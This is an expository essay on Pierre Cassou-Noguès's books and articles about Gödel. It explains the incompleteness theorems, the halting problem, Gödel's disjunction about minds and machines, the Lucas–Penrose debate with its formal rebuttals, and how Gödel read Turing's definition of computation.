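# Pierre Cassou-Noguès on Gödel, Turing and whether the mind is a machine

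## Background: the incompleteness theorems, Turing machines and Cassou-Noguès's books on Gödel

Mechanism, in the philosophy of mathematics, is the view that some machine could do all the mathematics a human mind can do. The logician Kurt Gödel (1906–1978) doubted it. Philosophers have long used his 1931 incompleteness theorems to argue against it, and Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, counts this among the theorems' best-known philosophical applications. Gödel himself drew a more guarded conclusion than most. He argued in 1951 that either the mind surpasses every finite machine in mathematics or some mathematical problems are absolutely undecidable, meaning that no human mind could find a proof that settles them. He published little in his later decades, so his views have to be learned largely from the Gödel Papers, thousands of pages of notes, drafts and letters held by Princeton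 University Library.

Pierre Cassou-Noguès (born 1971) is a French philosopher who studied those papers. He holds the agrégation in mathematics, a competitive French teaching qualification, and a doctorate in philosophy, and he is now a professor in Paris. Université Paris 8's *Pierre Cassou-Noguès* lists the machine "between science and imagination" and the relation of philosophy to fiction among his research themes. He has written two books on Gödel, *Gödel* (2004) and *Les démons de Gödel* (2007), and several articles. Of the articles, "Gödel et la thèse de Turing" (2008) deals most fully with machines.

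### Formal systems and the two theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving formulas, in which a machine can check whether each step follows the rules. The standard example is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms govern zero, addition, multiplication and the successor operation, which takes each number to the next. They also include induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with that property also has it, then every number has it. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule.

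A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. An inconsistent system is useless, since by ordinary logic it can prove every statement in its language. The German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to secure mathematics by proving formal systems consistent, and in 1928 he still assumed that Peano arithmetic was complete.

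Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. The theorem is that any consistent formal system in which one can carry out a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that there are statements it can neither prove nor disprove. His second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

The proof starts from a code. Gödel assigned a number to each symbol, and from these a number to each formula and to each column of formulas, so that one can pass mechanically from an expression to its number and back. Claims about proofs then become claims about numbers. That a given column proves a given formula, for instance, becomes an arithmetical relation between two numbers, which anyone can verify by calculating. For a system *F*, Gödel then constructed a sentence *G* such that *F* itself proves this equivalence:

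*G* holds if and only if no number is the code of a proof of *G* in *F*.

Informal accounts describe *G* as a sentence stating its own unprovability. Panu Raatikainen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, advises caution because the construction guarantees only that *G* and the claim that *G* is unprovable are true or false together, not that they have the same meaning. This equivalence is enough for the argument.

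Suppose that *F* proved *G*. Some number would then be the code of that proof. *F* is strong enough to verify the calculation, so it would also prove that such a number exists. By the equivalence, it would then prove the negation of *G*, and so be inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and no number is the code of a proof of *G*. This is the condition under which *G* holds, so *G* is true.

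Gödel also showed that *F* does not prove the negation of *G*, but for this he had to assume slightly more than the consistency of *F*. He assumed that *F* never proves that a number with some property exists while also proving, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it lacks the property. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed this extra assumption by using a more elaborate sentence in place of *G*.

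To assert *G* outright, one has to know that *F* is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, *F* cannot prove this if it is consistent. The first half of the argument above is elementary enough to carry out in *F*, so *F* proves that if *F* is consistent, then *G*. If *F* also proved its own consistency, it would prove *G*, which it cannot do. Consistency can still be proved by other means. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent using a stronger form of induction, which Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove.

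The first theorem concerns what is unprovable in a given formal system. Raatikainen points out that it is often misread as showing that there are truths nobody can prove. Adding *G* to *F* as a new axiom gives a system that proves *G* in one line. This larger system has its own Gödel sentence, as does every further extension that remains a consistent formal system. Even ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics, cannot prove some arithmetical truths. The theorems leave open whether some truths cannot be proved by any method that a mind could come to accept.

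### Turing machines and the halting problem

Gödel's 1931 paper dealt with one particular formal system and certain extensions of it. Stating the result for every formal system requires an exact definition of what a machine can check, and in 1931 nobody had a satisfactory one. Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a definition in the mid-1930s. The definitions turned out to be equivalent, but Gödel singled out Turing's analysis as the important one.

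A Turing machine is an idealised computer with finitely many internal states, a finite list of instructions and an unlimited tape. The tape is divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and the machine reads one square at a time. Its current state and what it reads determine what it writes in the square, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. For example, a machine can add one to a row of strokes with two instructions: if the square holds a stroke, move right; if it is blank, write a stroke and stop. If the second instruction is changed to write a stroke and move right, the machine never stops.

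In that case one can see at a glance that the machine will not stop. The halting problem is to find a general method for determining, from the description of any machine and its input, whether the machine ever stops. No machine can do this. Suppose that a machine *H* could. One could then build a machine *D* that takes the description of a machine *M* and uses *H* to find out whether *M* stops when given its own description as input. *D* then runs for ever if *M* stops, and stops if *M* does not. Given its own description, *D* stops if and only if it does not stop, so *H* cannot exist.

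One can still list the machines that halt. One runs the first machine for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, printing the description of each machine when it halts. Every halting machine eventually appears on the list. But a machine that is not yet on the list may never appear, and no amount of waiting can show that it won't. The halting machines thus form a set that a machine can list but cannot decide. Raatikainen considers the existence of such sets the essence of the first incompleteness theorem at its most abstract.

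A formal system is equivalent to a machine that prints theorems. Given a formal system, a machine can go through all finite sequences of formulas in order of length, check each one against the rules, and print the last formula of every sequence that passes, so that it eventually prints every theorem. Conversely, for any machine that prints formulas, we can define a proof of a formula as the step-by-step record of the machine's run up to the moment it prints that formula. Another machine can check such a record, which is all that the definition of a formal system requires.

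The unsolvability of the halting problem gives a second proof of incompleteness. If a system proved no falsehoods and settled, for each machine, whether it halts, then a machine could solve the halting problem by printing the system's theorems until it reached the one that answers the question. No machine can do this, so for any system that proves only truths, there is a machine for which the system doesn't settle whether it halts.

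If a machine could print exactly the arithmetical theorems that a human mind can prove, these would be the theorems of a formal system. If that system were consistent, its Gödel sentence would be true, but the machine would never print it. Philosophers disagree about what this implies about minds.

### The introduction of 2004

Cassou-Noguès's *Gödel* is a 190-page book in the Les Belles Lettres series "Figures du savoir". In *Pierre Cassou-Noguès, Gödel*, Yvon Gauthier (2005) of the Université de Montréal goes through it chapter by chapter. He thought it better balanced and better informed than Cassou-Noguès's earlier book on Hilbert, which he had found rather incomplete.

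The first chapter puts Gödel in the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's fictional library of all possible books, to teach Georg Cantor's diagonal method. The method takes a list of endless rows of digits and changes the first digit of the first row, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal. The changed digits form a new row that differs from every row on the list in at least one place. Jules Richard turned this into a paradox by applying the method to a list of all the numbers that can be defined in finitely many words. The procedure then defines, in finitely many words, a number missing from the list. Henri Poincaré, who appears in the chapter as one of the library's readers, saw a vicious circle here, because the definition refers to the set of all definable numbers, to which the number it defines would have to belong.

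Gödel then assumes that the books contain no contradiction and uses the diagonal to show that the library lacks a book, and that one has to leave the library to show this. The device fits the first theorem well but the second a little loosely, because *F* can itself prove that it omits *G* if it is consistent, and only its consistency has to be proved outside *F*. Gauthier finds the device very effective for teaching. His reservation is that Cassou-Noguès contrasts ideal fictions with mathematical reality, whereas Gauthier would have contrasted constructive methods restricted to the finite with realism about the infinite.

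The next chapter covers the history of set theory and of the three schools that tried to give mathematics a foundation: Bertrand Russell's logicism, L. E. J. Brouwer's intuitionism and Hilbert's formalism. Here Gauthier misses the distinction between first-order logic, whose variables range over numbers alone, and second-order logic, whose variables also range over properties of numbers. The omission matters because only the second-order version of the Peano axioms fixes the structure of the natural numbers uniquely.

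The chapter on the incompleteness theorem is informal. Gauthier calls it clear, and rigorous enough to give a fair idea of the proof, though brief on how the coding works. He disagrees with it on one philosophical point. He says Cassou-Noguès rules out an "internal" proof that arithmetic is consistent and supposes that one must accept an actual infinity, whereas Gödel left open the possibility of such a proof. "Internal" presumably means a proof by elementary arithmetical reasoning that the system in question fails to capture, since the second theorem excludes a proof inside the system itself.

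The book covers the work of Turing, Church and Stephen Kleene on computability and treats the halting problem at length. Gauthier describes that problem as the Turing-machine version of incompleteness. He complains that Cassou-Noguès says little about the difference between listing a set and deciding it, and prefers to discuss the limits of the human mind and Gödel's "rationalist optimism", his confidence that reason can settle mathematical questions. Of Gauthier's criticisms, this one bears most directly on minds and machines, because the mind is being compared with a machine that lists theorems. A reader who assumes the machine can also decide whether any given statement is a theorem will misjudge what the comparison requires.

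Gauthier's other corrections mostly concern set theory and intuitionistic logic. The book gives a chapter to the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel proved that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either. Cassou-Noguès credits Ernst Zermelo with the layered picture of the universe of sets, but Gauthier credits John von Neumann. Gauthier also objects to calling Gödel's "constructible" model "constructive", because the ordinals (counting numbers extended into the infinite) that index its levels are arbitrary. Cassou-Noguès seems to grant this a few pages later.

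The last chapter covers Gödel's Dialectica interpretation, named after the journal that published it in 1958. It extends Hilbert's elementary standpoint by admitting computable functions that take other functions as inputs. Gauthier adds that Gödel's earlier translation of classical arithmetic into intuitionistic arithmetic works in only one direction, and that Andrei Kolmogorov had anticipated it. Gauthier agrees with Cassou-Noguès that the Dialectica interpretation cannot serve as an ultimate foundation for elementary arithmetic. The book's conclusion returns to the idea of the mind as a machine and extends Gödel's late reflections to the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's "mirror stage". Despite his corrections, Gauthier recommends the book as an excellent introduction.

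### *Les démons de Gödel*

Zalamea (2009), in *Los Demonios de Gödel*, traces Cassou-Noguès's second book, *Les Démons de Gödel* (2007), to three stays in Princeton between 2004 and 2006, when he worked on Gödel's unpublished manuscripts. Cassou-Noguès also drew on Gödel's many letters to his mother. According to the publisher, Seuil, the book is the first study in French of Gödel's notes, and it portrays a Gödel who believed in angels and the devil and tried over the years to work such ideas into a logically coherent system.

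In his review *Gödel et le tambour de Dada*, Jean-Michel Kantor writes that the question of Cassou-Noguès's book is how Gödel's logic, his philosophy and his delusions fit together. The philosophy and the delusions are hard to tell apart. Gödel adopted Leibniz's doctrine that the world consists of monads, simple mind-like substances, and Kantor quotes him as holding that an electron or a piece of stone has experiences too. He also thought that a particular organ, a "pineal eye", perceives mathematical objects. Cassou-Noguès asks whether Gödel was mad or a Leibnizian, and Kantor wonders whether he might have been both.

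The book has five parts. Zalamea describes the first as a study of what "madness" means in Gödel's case and the second as a study of the apparent reality of immaterial objects. The third covers incompleteness, along with Turing, the reflexivity of the mind, the brain and death, and devils. The fourth compares Gödel with Emil Post, another pioneer of the theory of computation who suffered from mental illness, and the fifth is on metaphysics. Cassou-Noguès writes partly in the first person and inserts short fictions. He describes his unease among the manuscripts, tries to put himself in Gödel's place, and stages a "dialogue" with him in the archive.

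Zalamea, a mathematician at the Universidad Nacional de Colombia, admires all this without reserve. He finds the documentary evidence overwhelming and the book unique, because its form reproduces the mixture of delirium and lucidity it describes. Kantor is less enthusiastic and calls the reconstructions "completely conjectural", but he thinks they offer an original view of genius and madness and that the attempt was worth the risk of misuse.

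The two verdicts are compatible. Zalamea's evidence concerns whether Gödel had these preoccupations, which manuscripts in his own hand can establish. Kantor's doubt is about how the preoccupations connect with one another and with the logic, which is harder to document. The dates do not help establish a connection with the logic. Zalamea traces the obsessions through at least the last forty years of Gödel's life, back to about 1938, seven years after the incompleteness paper. Kantor reports serious mental trouble as early as 1930, but that is no evidence that the later metaphysics shaped the theorems. The publisher's promise that the notes cast new light on the mathematical discoveries is therefore the least supported part of the project.

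Kantor also thinks the book may not stress enough how little philosophy follows from incompleteness alone. The theorems do not imply that mathematical objects exist independently of us, that all knowledge has limits, or that there is a God. Gödel reached his philosophical system by adding premises to them.

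## What incompleteness shows about minds and machines: Gödel's disjunction

Gödel gave the Gibbs Lecture, *Some basic theorems on the foundations of mathematics and their philosophical implications*, at Brown University on 26 December 1951. He concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely undecidable problems about Diophantine equations. Diophantine equations are polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, for which one seeks whole-number solutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007), he listed the lecture among works he could publish, but it did not appear in his lifetime.

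### Deriving the disjunction

The argument compares what a machine prints, what the mind can prove and what is true. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out the assumptions behind it. The mind is idealised, so it has no limits of time or memory and proves only true statements. The argument considers only the mind's mathematical output, not other abilities such as falling in love. It also assumes that every arithmetical statement is either true or false.

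Now suppose that a machine *M* prints exactly the arithmetical statements that this mind can prove.

1. The mind proves only truths, so *M* prints only truths. *M* is therefore consistent.
2. *M* amounts to a formal system, so one can express its consistency as an arithmetical statement, Con(*M*). This statement is true.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, *M* never prints Con(*M*). It never prints the negation either, because the negation is false.
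4. The mind can prove only what *M* prints, so it can prove neither Con(*M*) nor its negation. Con(*M*) is absolutely undecidable.

So either there is such a machine and some problems are absolutely undecidable, or no machine matches the mind. The argument also works if *M* prints more than the mind can prove, provided that it prints only truths, since the mind still cannot prove Con(*M*). This justifies Gödel's word "surpasses", because a mind that can settle every arithmetical question proves everything that any truthful machine prints, and more.

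The "or" is inclusive, and Gödel noted that there are "strictly speaking, three alternatives". The mind may surpass every machine and be able to solve every problem. It may be equivalent to a machine and face problems it can never solve. Or it may surpass every machine and still face such problems. The theorem excludes only a mind that is equivalent to a machine and can solve every problem.

Gödel did not rule out *M*. He argued that if such a machine exists, we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it prints is correct. A proof that its output is correct would also prove Con(*M*), which *M* never prints, so *M* would not match the mind. He also saw how we could fail to notice such a machine. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic can prove it, third-order arithmetic can prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so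 on. Someone who moves to ever stronger systems in this way may feel that the mind is inexhaustible. If *M* prints everything that such a person could ever prove, the feeling is mistaken and comes from the mind's inability to understand its own workings.

Gödel believed that both sides of the disjunction count against materialism. He argued that if the mind surpasses every machine, its workings cannot reduce to those of the brain, which appears to be a finite machine of neurons and their connections. He also argued that if there are absolutely undecidable problems, mathematics cannot be merely our own creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. Neither inference follows from the theorems alone, and the premise about creators is doubtful, since the people who devised chess fixed its rules without learning whether White can always force a win.

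### Why Gödel thought the mind surpasses machines

Roman Kossak states in his preface to *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020) that Gödel believed both sides of the disjunction. Gödel's own words are evidence against this. In *Gödel's Modernism*, van Atten and Kennedy quote a 1963 draft letter to the publisher TIME in which Gödel called the alternative that the mind surpasses every machine the more probable one on philosophical grounds. In another version of the passage, he conjectured that this alternative was true and that phenomenology might verify it. Phenomenology is Edmund Husserl's method of studying how things present themselves to consciousness, and Gödel hoped to apply it to the processes of reasoning.

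The letter shows which side he favoured, but not that he rejected the other. His remarks to the logician Hao Wang in the 1970s show that he did. He told Wang that combining incompleteness with Hilbert's rationalistic attitude gives the "sharp result" that the mind is not mechanical. That attitude, which is the rationalist optimism Cassou-Noguès discusses, is the conviction that we can answer by reason every mathematical question we can clearly pose. On this view, no problem is absolutely undecidable, and since one side of the disjunction must hold, the mind must surpass every machine. Koellner also reads Gödel this way, as does Yong Cheng in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019).

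The conclusion therefore depends on Gödel's optimism, for which he gave Wang two arguments in 1972. One is that reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer while insisting that only reason could answer them. The other is inductive. In a few areas, such as equations of the first degree and equations of the second degree in two unknowns, mathematicians have found complete and beautiful solutions. Gödel thought this so improbable in advance that even a few such cases were strong evidence.

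Neither argument is strong. Van Atten and Kennedy describe the first as a deduction from the essence of reason, which Gödel would naturally have attempted within phenomenology, but asking a question does not commit anyone to being able to answer it. The second, inductive argument relies on a biased sample, because mathematicians develop theories most fully where the problems turn out to be tractable. The complete solutions Gödel cites are also methods a machine could follow. By the early 1970s Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, had shown that no such method works for all Diophantine equations. Gödel could reply that each equation may still be solved with some new idea, which is possible, but successes with mechanical methods are poor evidence for it.

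Gödel had not always been so confident. In lectures around 1939 and 1940 he suspected that certain questions connected with the continuum hypothesis were absolutely undecidable. Van Atten and Kennedy explain that he was then considering only the new axioms that the incompleteness theorem suggests. By 1947 he expected a deeper analysis of the concept of set to supply other axioms. Cheng reports that Gödel thought the mind differs from a machine in this ability to find new axioms. Gödel later based a separate argument on the mind's continuing growth.

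Gödel never claimed to have proved that the mind surpasses every machine. He told Wang that a proof still needed a solution to the "intensional paradoxes", which arise when concepts such as truth apply to themselves. Once these were solved, he expected "a clear proof that mind is not machine".

### Lucas and Benacerraf

In "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that incompleteness refutes mechanism outright. Given any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, Lucas constructs its Gödel sentence. The machine cannot prove this sentence, but he can see that it is true, so he is not that machine. Since this reasoning applies to every such machine, he concludes that he is not a machine at all. Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989.

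The difficulty is in explaining how Lucas sees that the sentence is true. The machine can itself prove that if it is consistent, the sentence is true, so to do better Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent. He may well know this about Peano arithmetic, but Koellner gives an example of a system that nobody knew to be consistent when he wrote in 2018. The system is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and the hypothesis was still open.

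Koellner's point holds whichever open problem one chooses. To know of every system whether it is consistent, one would have to know the truth of every statement of the same logical form as Con(*M*). No machine can print all the true statements of this form and no false ones, so anyone who starts by claiming this ability for the mind has already assumed that the mind is not a machine.

The same doubt applies to one's own reasoning. A core objection to Lucas and Penrose, according to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), is that humans cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. The paper traces objections to arguments like theirs back to Turing in 1950.

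Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper first published in 1967, grants Lucas that whatever a person can prove is true and asks what follows. He takes a machine *W* and makes three assumptions about it:

- The person can prove that *W* includes elementary arithmetic.
- The person can prove that everything *W* proves is also within the person's own power to prove.
- *W* proves everything the person can prove.

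The person can argue that whatever they prove is true, and hence that their theorems are consistent. The second assumption then lets them prove that *W* is consistent, and the first lets them express this as an arithmetical statement about *W*'s program. By the third assumption, *W* proves this statement too. *W* therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. But *W* proves only what the person can prove, which is true, so *W* cannot be inconsistent.

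The three assumptions therefore cannot all be true, but the contradiction does not show which is false. A mechanist can keep the third and give up one of the others. Benacerraf concludes that he may be a Turing machine whose program is so complex that he cannot find out which machine he is. Constructing a machine's Gödel sentence requires its program, which watching a closed box print theorems may not reveal. Even a printed copy of the right program would not help Lucas, because if Benacerraf is the machine it describes, he cannot prove both that the machine includes arithmetic and that he can prove everything the machine proves.

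In *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) replied that his argument is a recipe for refuting any particular claim a mechanist makes, not a single proof of this kind. Suppose the mechanist says that a particular machine is equivalent to Lucas. An inconsistent machine could not be equivalent to him, so the mechanist has granted that this one is consistent. Lucas can then assert its Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove. If the mechanist refuses to name a machine, Lucas considers the thesis empty. He also finds it "omega-inconsistent", because it implies that he is one of the numbered machines, although he can show for each number that he is not that machine.

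The reply does not complete Lucas's argument. The mechanist gives Lucas only a conditional claim, that if he is equivalent to the named machine, its Gödel sentence is true. He can assert the sentence on the mechanist's word, but he has not proved it. If the mechanist is right, Lucas cannot prove it, because the machine cannot. So for each machine, Lucas has shown only that he cannot prove he is equivalent to it, and he may still be equivalent to it. The charge of omega-inconsistency fails for the same reason.

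His complaint that the thesis is empty is stronger, since mechanism would explain little about anyone if we could never identify the machine. But the obstacle is only to mathematical proof, and the theorems don't prevent a scientist from gathering good empirical evidence that a particular machine matches a particular mind.

### What the formal results prove

Later logicians made the difference between being a machine and knowing which machine one is exact. Koellner presents their results in a system called EAT, an extension of Peano arithmetic. It adds standard principles of truth for statements that do not themselves mention truth, and an operator *K*, where *K*φ means that the idealised mind can prove φ. Four principles govern *K*:

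- The mind can prove every truth of first-order logic.
- If it can prove φ and can prove that φ implies ψ, it can prove ψ.
- Whatever it can prove is true.
- If it can prove φ, it can prove that it can prove φ.

The mind can also prove all the axioms of EAT. These assumptions are generous, since most logical truths are too long for any actual person to read. Koellner makes them deliberately, because the more power he gives the mind, the easier it should be to show that it surpasses every machine. If one still cannot show this, the failure is more significant.

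William Reinhardt proved that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. In this sense Gödel was right to call it a mathematically established fact. Reinhardt also distinguished three versions of mechanism, which fare differently:

| Claim about the idealised mind | Status in EAT |
|---|---|
| Some machine prints exactly what the mind can prove. | Consistent with EAT (Reinhardt) |
| The mind can prove that some machine does so. | Consistent with EAT (Timothy Carlson) |
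| There is a particular machine of which the mind can prove this. | Refutable in EAT (Reinhardt) |

The mind could therefore be a machine, and could even prove that it is one, as long as it cannot prove which one. It follows that EAT contains no proof that the mind surpasses every machine. Koellner believes that EAT includes every assumption Lucas and the early Penrose state explicitly, so a successful argument would need further assumptions or a different framework.

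Penrose offered a new argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He supposes that he is equivalent to a system *F* and adds the statement "I am *F*" to it. If the supposition is true, the enlarged system is sound, so its Gödel sentence is true. Penrose can see that the sentence is true if he is *F*, but the enlarged system cannot prove it. He concludes that he is not *F*. The argument does not require him to know which system he is.

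Formalising it requires notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability themselves. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, builds such a system, DTK. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there. DTK can neither prove nor refute that the mind surpasses every machine, and the same holds for the claim that there are absolutely undecidable statements. This remains so when Koellner strengthens the principles for provability, and he gives reasons to expect the same under any plausible change to the theory of truth. Gödel hoped that a solution to the paradoxes would bring a proof, but DTK, which offers one way of handling them, does not provide one.

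These results depend on the axioms for *K*, and one may doubt whether "what an idealised mind can prove" is a definite notion. Koellner is sceptical of the terms of the debate. Kashtan (2020), in *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, quotes Stewart Shapiro's view that no plausible version of mechanism is precise enough for the incompleteness theorems to undermine. Kashtan answers that this should not comfort mechanists, who should want their view to survive the argument because it is right, not because it is vague. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) reports a consensus among logicians who accept the notions involved that Gödel's argument for the disjunction is definitive, but that there is no compelling evidence for or against either disjunct.

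*Provability of Consistency* (2026) replies to Lucas and Penrose by arguing that Con(*M*), the statement of its own consistency that a machine *M* cannot prove, is stronger than genuine consistency requires. On this view, a method that takes any given derivation and proves that it does not end in a contradiction is enough, and Peano arithmetic can verify such a method for its own derivations. If this is right, machines do not have the limitation that Lucas and Penrose attribute to them. The disjunction is unaffected, because its derivation needs only a true arithmetical statement that *M* never prints, and Con(*M*) is still one.

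### Cassou-Noguès on the mind and the machine

Cassou-Noguès's own answer is much harder to establish than Gödel's. Gauthier reports that the discussion of rationalist optimism in *Gödel* (2004), from about page 100, leads to a theory of concepts, which seems to have been Gödel's main interest in his last years. The discussion describes Gödel's thought and does not show that Cassou-Noguès shares the optimism.

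He speaks more for himself in the book's conclusion, where he turns to Lacan. In Lacan's mirror stage, an infant identifies with its reflection and forms its sense of self from an image. Gauthier quotes Cassou-Noguès as extending "the circle of impredicativity" into "the circle of the imaginary". Impredicativity is the circularity that Poincaré saw in Richard's paradox. The parallel may be that a mind picturing itself as a machine is also part of what it is trying to define. If so, Cassou-Noguès is asking how people come to see themselves as machines, which is a different question from whether a machine could print everything they can prove.

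This reading is conjectural. Gauthier devotes one sentence to the conclusion, and he does not attribute to Cassou-Noguès any position on mechanism or absolutely undecidable problems.

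## How Gödel read Turing's definition of computation

In a note added to his incompleteness paper in 1963, Gödel credited Turing with a "precise and unquestionably adequate definition" of a formal system. He wrote that with this definition one can prove the incompleteness theorems for every consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic. The definition relies on Turing's thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every finite procedure. But in a 1972 note, "A philosophical error in Turing's work", Gödel rejected an argument he attributed to Turing, that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022) recounts that the philosopher Judd Webb asked how Gödel could "enjoy the generality conferred on his results by Turing's work" if he thought the work mistaken.

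Cassou-Noguès (2008), in *Gödel et la thèse de Turing*, takes up this puzzle by tracing Gödel's thinking, mostly through unpublished notes in the Gödel Papers. He says he will not judge whether Gödel's arguments are right, but he does call one of them fairly weak.

### Looking for a definition, 1931–1937

Applying the first theorem to every formal system requires a general definition of the calculations used to check proofs. In 1931 Gödel used a narrower class, now called the primitive recursive functions. In the simplest of these, each value is calculated from the previous one by a fixed rule. Wilhelm Ackermann had already found a function that anyone can calculate but is outside this class. If recognising a system's axioms took a calculation like Ackermann's, the system would still be formal in the ordinary sense, but the theorem as Gödel stated it would not apply.

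Gödel told the philosopher Ernest Nagel in 1957 that only Turing's work had made it "completely clear" that his own proof applied to every formal system containing arithmetic.

Gödel seems at first to have doubted that a general definition was possible. In 1933 he wrote, and then struck out, a remark that one cannot describe all calculating procedures. A deleted remark is weak evidence of a settled view, but his reaction to Church the next year is consistent with it. Church proposed to identify the calculable functions with those definable in his lambda calculus, a notation for building functions and applying them to one another. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, quotes a letter in which Church reported that Gödel found the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel suggested instead stating axioms that express the accepted properties of calculability and seeing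 what followed.

In his 1934 lectures at Princeton, Gödel defined the "general recursive" functions, whose values one can calculate from a list of equations by substituting numerals for variables and replacing equals with equals. The definition came in the last paragraph, and he did not use it to extend the incompleteness theorem. In a footnote on finite calculation, he spoke only of a "heuristic principle". Cassou-Noguès concludes that Gödel still regarded calculability as undefined.

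Gödel's recollections of this period conflict. In the 1960s he wrote to Martin Davis, who was reprinting the lectures, that he had not put forward a thesis like Church's in 1934. In a draft of the same letter he claimed that he had. In another letter he told Davis that he had stated an equivalent thesis in a 1936 paper. Cassou-Noguès suspects that Gödel was either unsure in retrospect or unwilling to leave all the credit to Church.

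The 1936 paper does observe that any function computable in second-order arithmetic, third-order arithmetic and so on is already computable in first-order arithmetic. Cassou-Noguès replies that this would not have shown Gödel that these were all the calculable functions, because Gödel thought there might be some that elementary arithmetic cannot express. Sieg also points out a danger of circularity, since one cannot define calculation by what formal systems can compute and also define formal systems by what one can calculate.

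Turing's paper on computable numbers changed Gödel's mind. In a lecture he drafted in the late 1930s, Gödel wrote that Turing had established "beyond any doubt" that the definition by equations was correct. According to Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, Gödel was then relying on Turing's theorem that machines and equations yield the same functions, and not yet on Turing's analysis of a person calculating.

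Gödel explained his preference for Turing in a draft from the 1960s. Church's definition had picked out the right functions, and its adequacy had been "highly probable". But in his view only the definitions by Turing and Emil Post were "intensionally adequate", meaning that they also captured the concept itself. Similarly, an equilateral triangle can be defined by its equal sides or by its equal angles, and both definitions pick out the same triangles, but only the first gives the meaning of the word.

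### What Gödel meant by "mechanical"

Gödel had already used the concept that he thought Turing had captured. In a lecture of 1933 he explained that the rules of inference in a formal system concern only the outward structure of formulas, not their meaning, so someone who knew nothing about mathematics could apply them, and so could a machine. In his draft he added that one could "easily devise a machine" to produce as many correct consequences of the axioms as one liked. The only trouble was that it would produce them at random, rather than the ones that were wanted. The logician Gottlob Frege and John von Neumann had already described reasoning in such terms, but Cassou-Noguès finds no description before Turing's as clear as the one in this lecture and its draft. Gödel lacked an exact description of the machine and, in Cassou-Noguès's view, did not realise that one was possible.

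He described a similar machine, this one with a crank, in an introductory logic course at the University of Notre Dame in 1939. At each turn it writes down a logical truth of the predicate calculus, the logic of "all" and "some", and every such truth eventually appears if someone keeps turning. In *Logic Lectures* (2017), the edition of the course, Gödel calls it "a thinking machine in the literal sense of the word". For the simpler calculus of propositions, the logic of connectives such as "and" and "not", he imagined a typewriter that rings a bell when someone types a logical truth. He told his students that nobody can build such a typewriter for the whole predicate calculus. It would have to decide whether any given formula is a logical truth, while the crank machine only has to list the logical truths.

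Gödel concluded that a machine could never replace the human mind even for this "comparatively simple question". This does not follow, because the result shows that no machine can decide every case but leaves open whether people can.

Cassou-Noguès published extracts from the course in *Gödel's Introduction to Logic in 1939* (2009), and *Logic Lectures* acknowledges a debt to his reading of the manuscript. He points out that the passage on the crank machine does not name Turing, although Gödel knew Turing's work by then. He takes this as a sign that Gödel thought Turing had made precise a machine that Gödel himself had imagined six years earlier. Gödel did make the connection in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture, where he required a finite machine "in the precise sense of a 'Turing machine'".

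### The archive note and the 1964 postscript

In an undated note in the Gödel Papers, Gödel defines mechanical and non-mechanical procedures. A mechanical procedure is one that a machine can carry out if it has finitely many parts, finitely many relevant states or positions for each part, and as much paper as it needs. A non-mechanical procedure involves meaning as an element that one cannot eliminate, and it solves a whole class of problems that no Turing machine solves.

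Cassou-Noguès argues that the second definition amounts to a thesis. If "mechanical" simply meant "possible for a Turing machine", Gödel would have written an empty identity. The word must therefore have the sense it had for him before Turing. On this reading, Gödel holds two things:

- By definition, the rules of a mechanical procedure look only at the shape of symbols and ignore their meaning.
- By Turing's thesis, as Gödel understands it, the mechanical procedures are exactly those that a Turing machine can carry out.

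The note alone does not establish this. It opens with the German for "precise formulation", so Gödel may have been stipulating how he would use the words rather than stating an empty identity. It also has the same archive number as drafts from 1964, which suggests that he wrote it long after he first read Turing. A remark in the 1972 revision of his *Dialectica* paper is better evidence. He wrote there that it would be meaningless to ask whether Turing's definition was adequate if "mechanically computable" had not already had a clear though unanalysed meaning.

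Evidence from within a few years of Turing's paper also supports Cassou-Noguès. In a draft lecture from the late 1930s, as Sieg quotes it, Gödel credited Turing with establishing the correct definition of "mechanical computability". Cassou-Noguès quotes the same sentence without the word "mechanical", so he misses this support.

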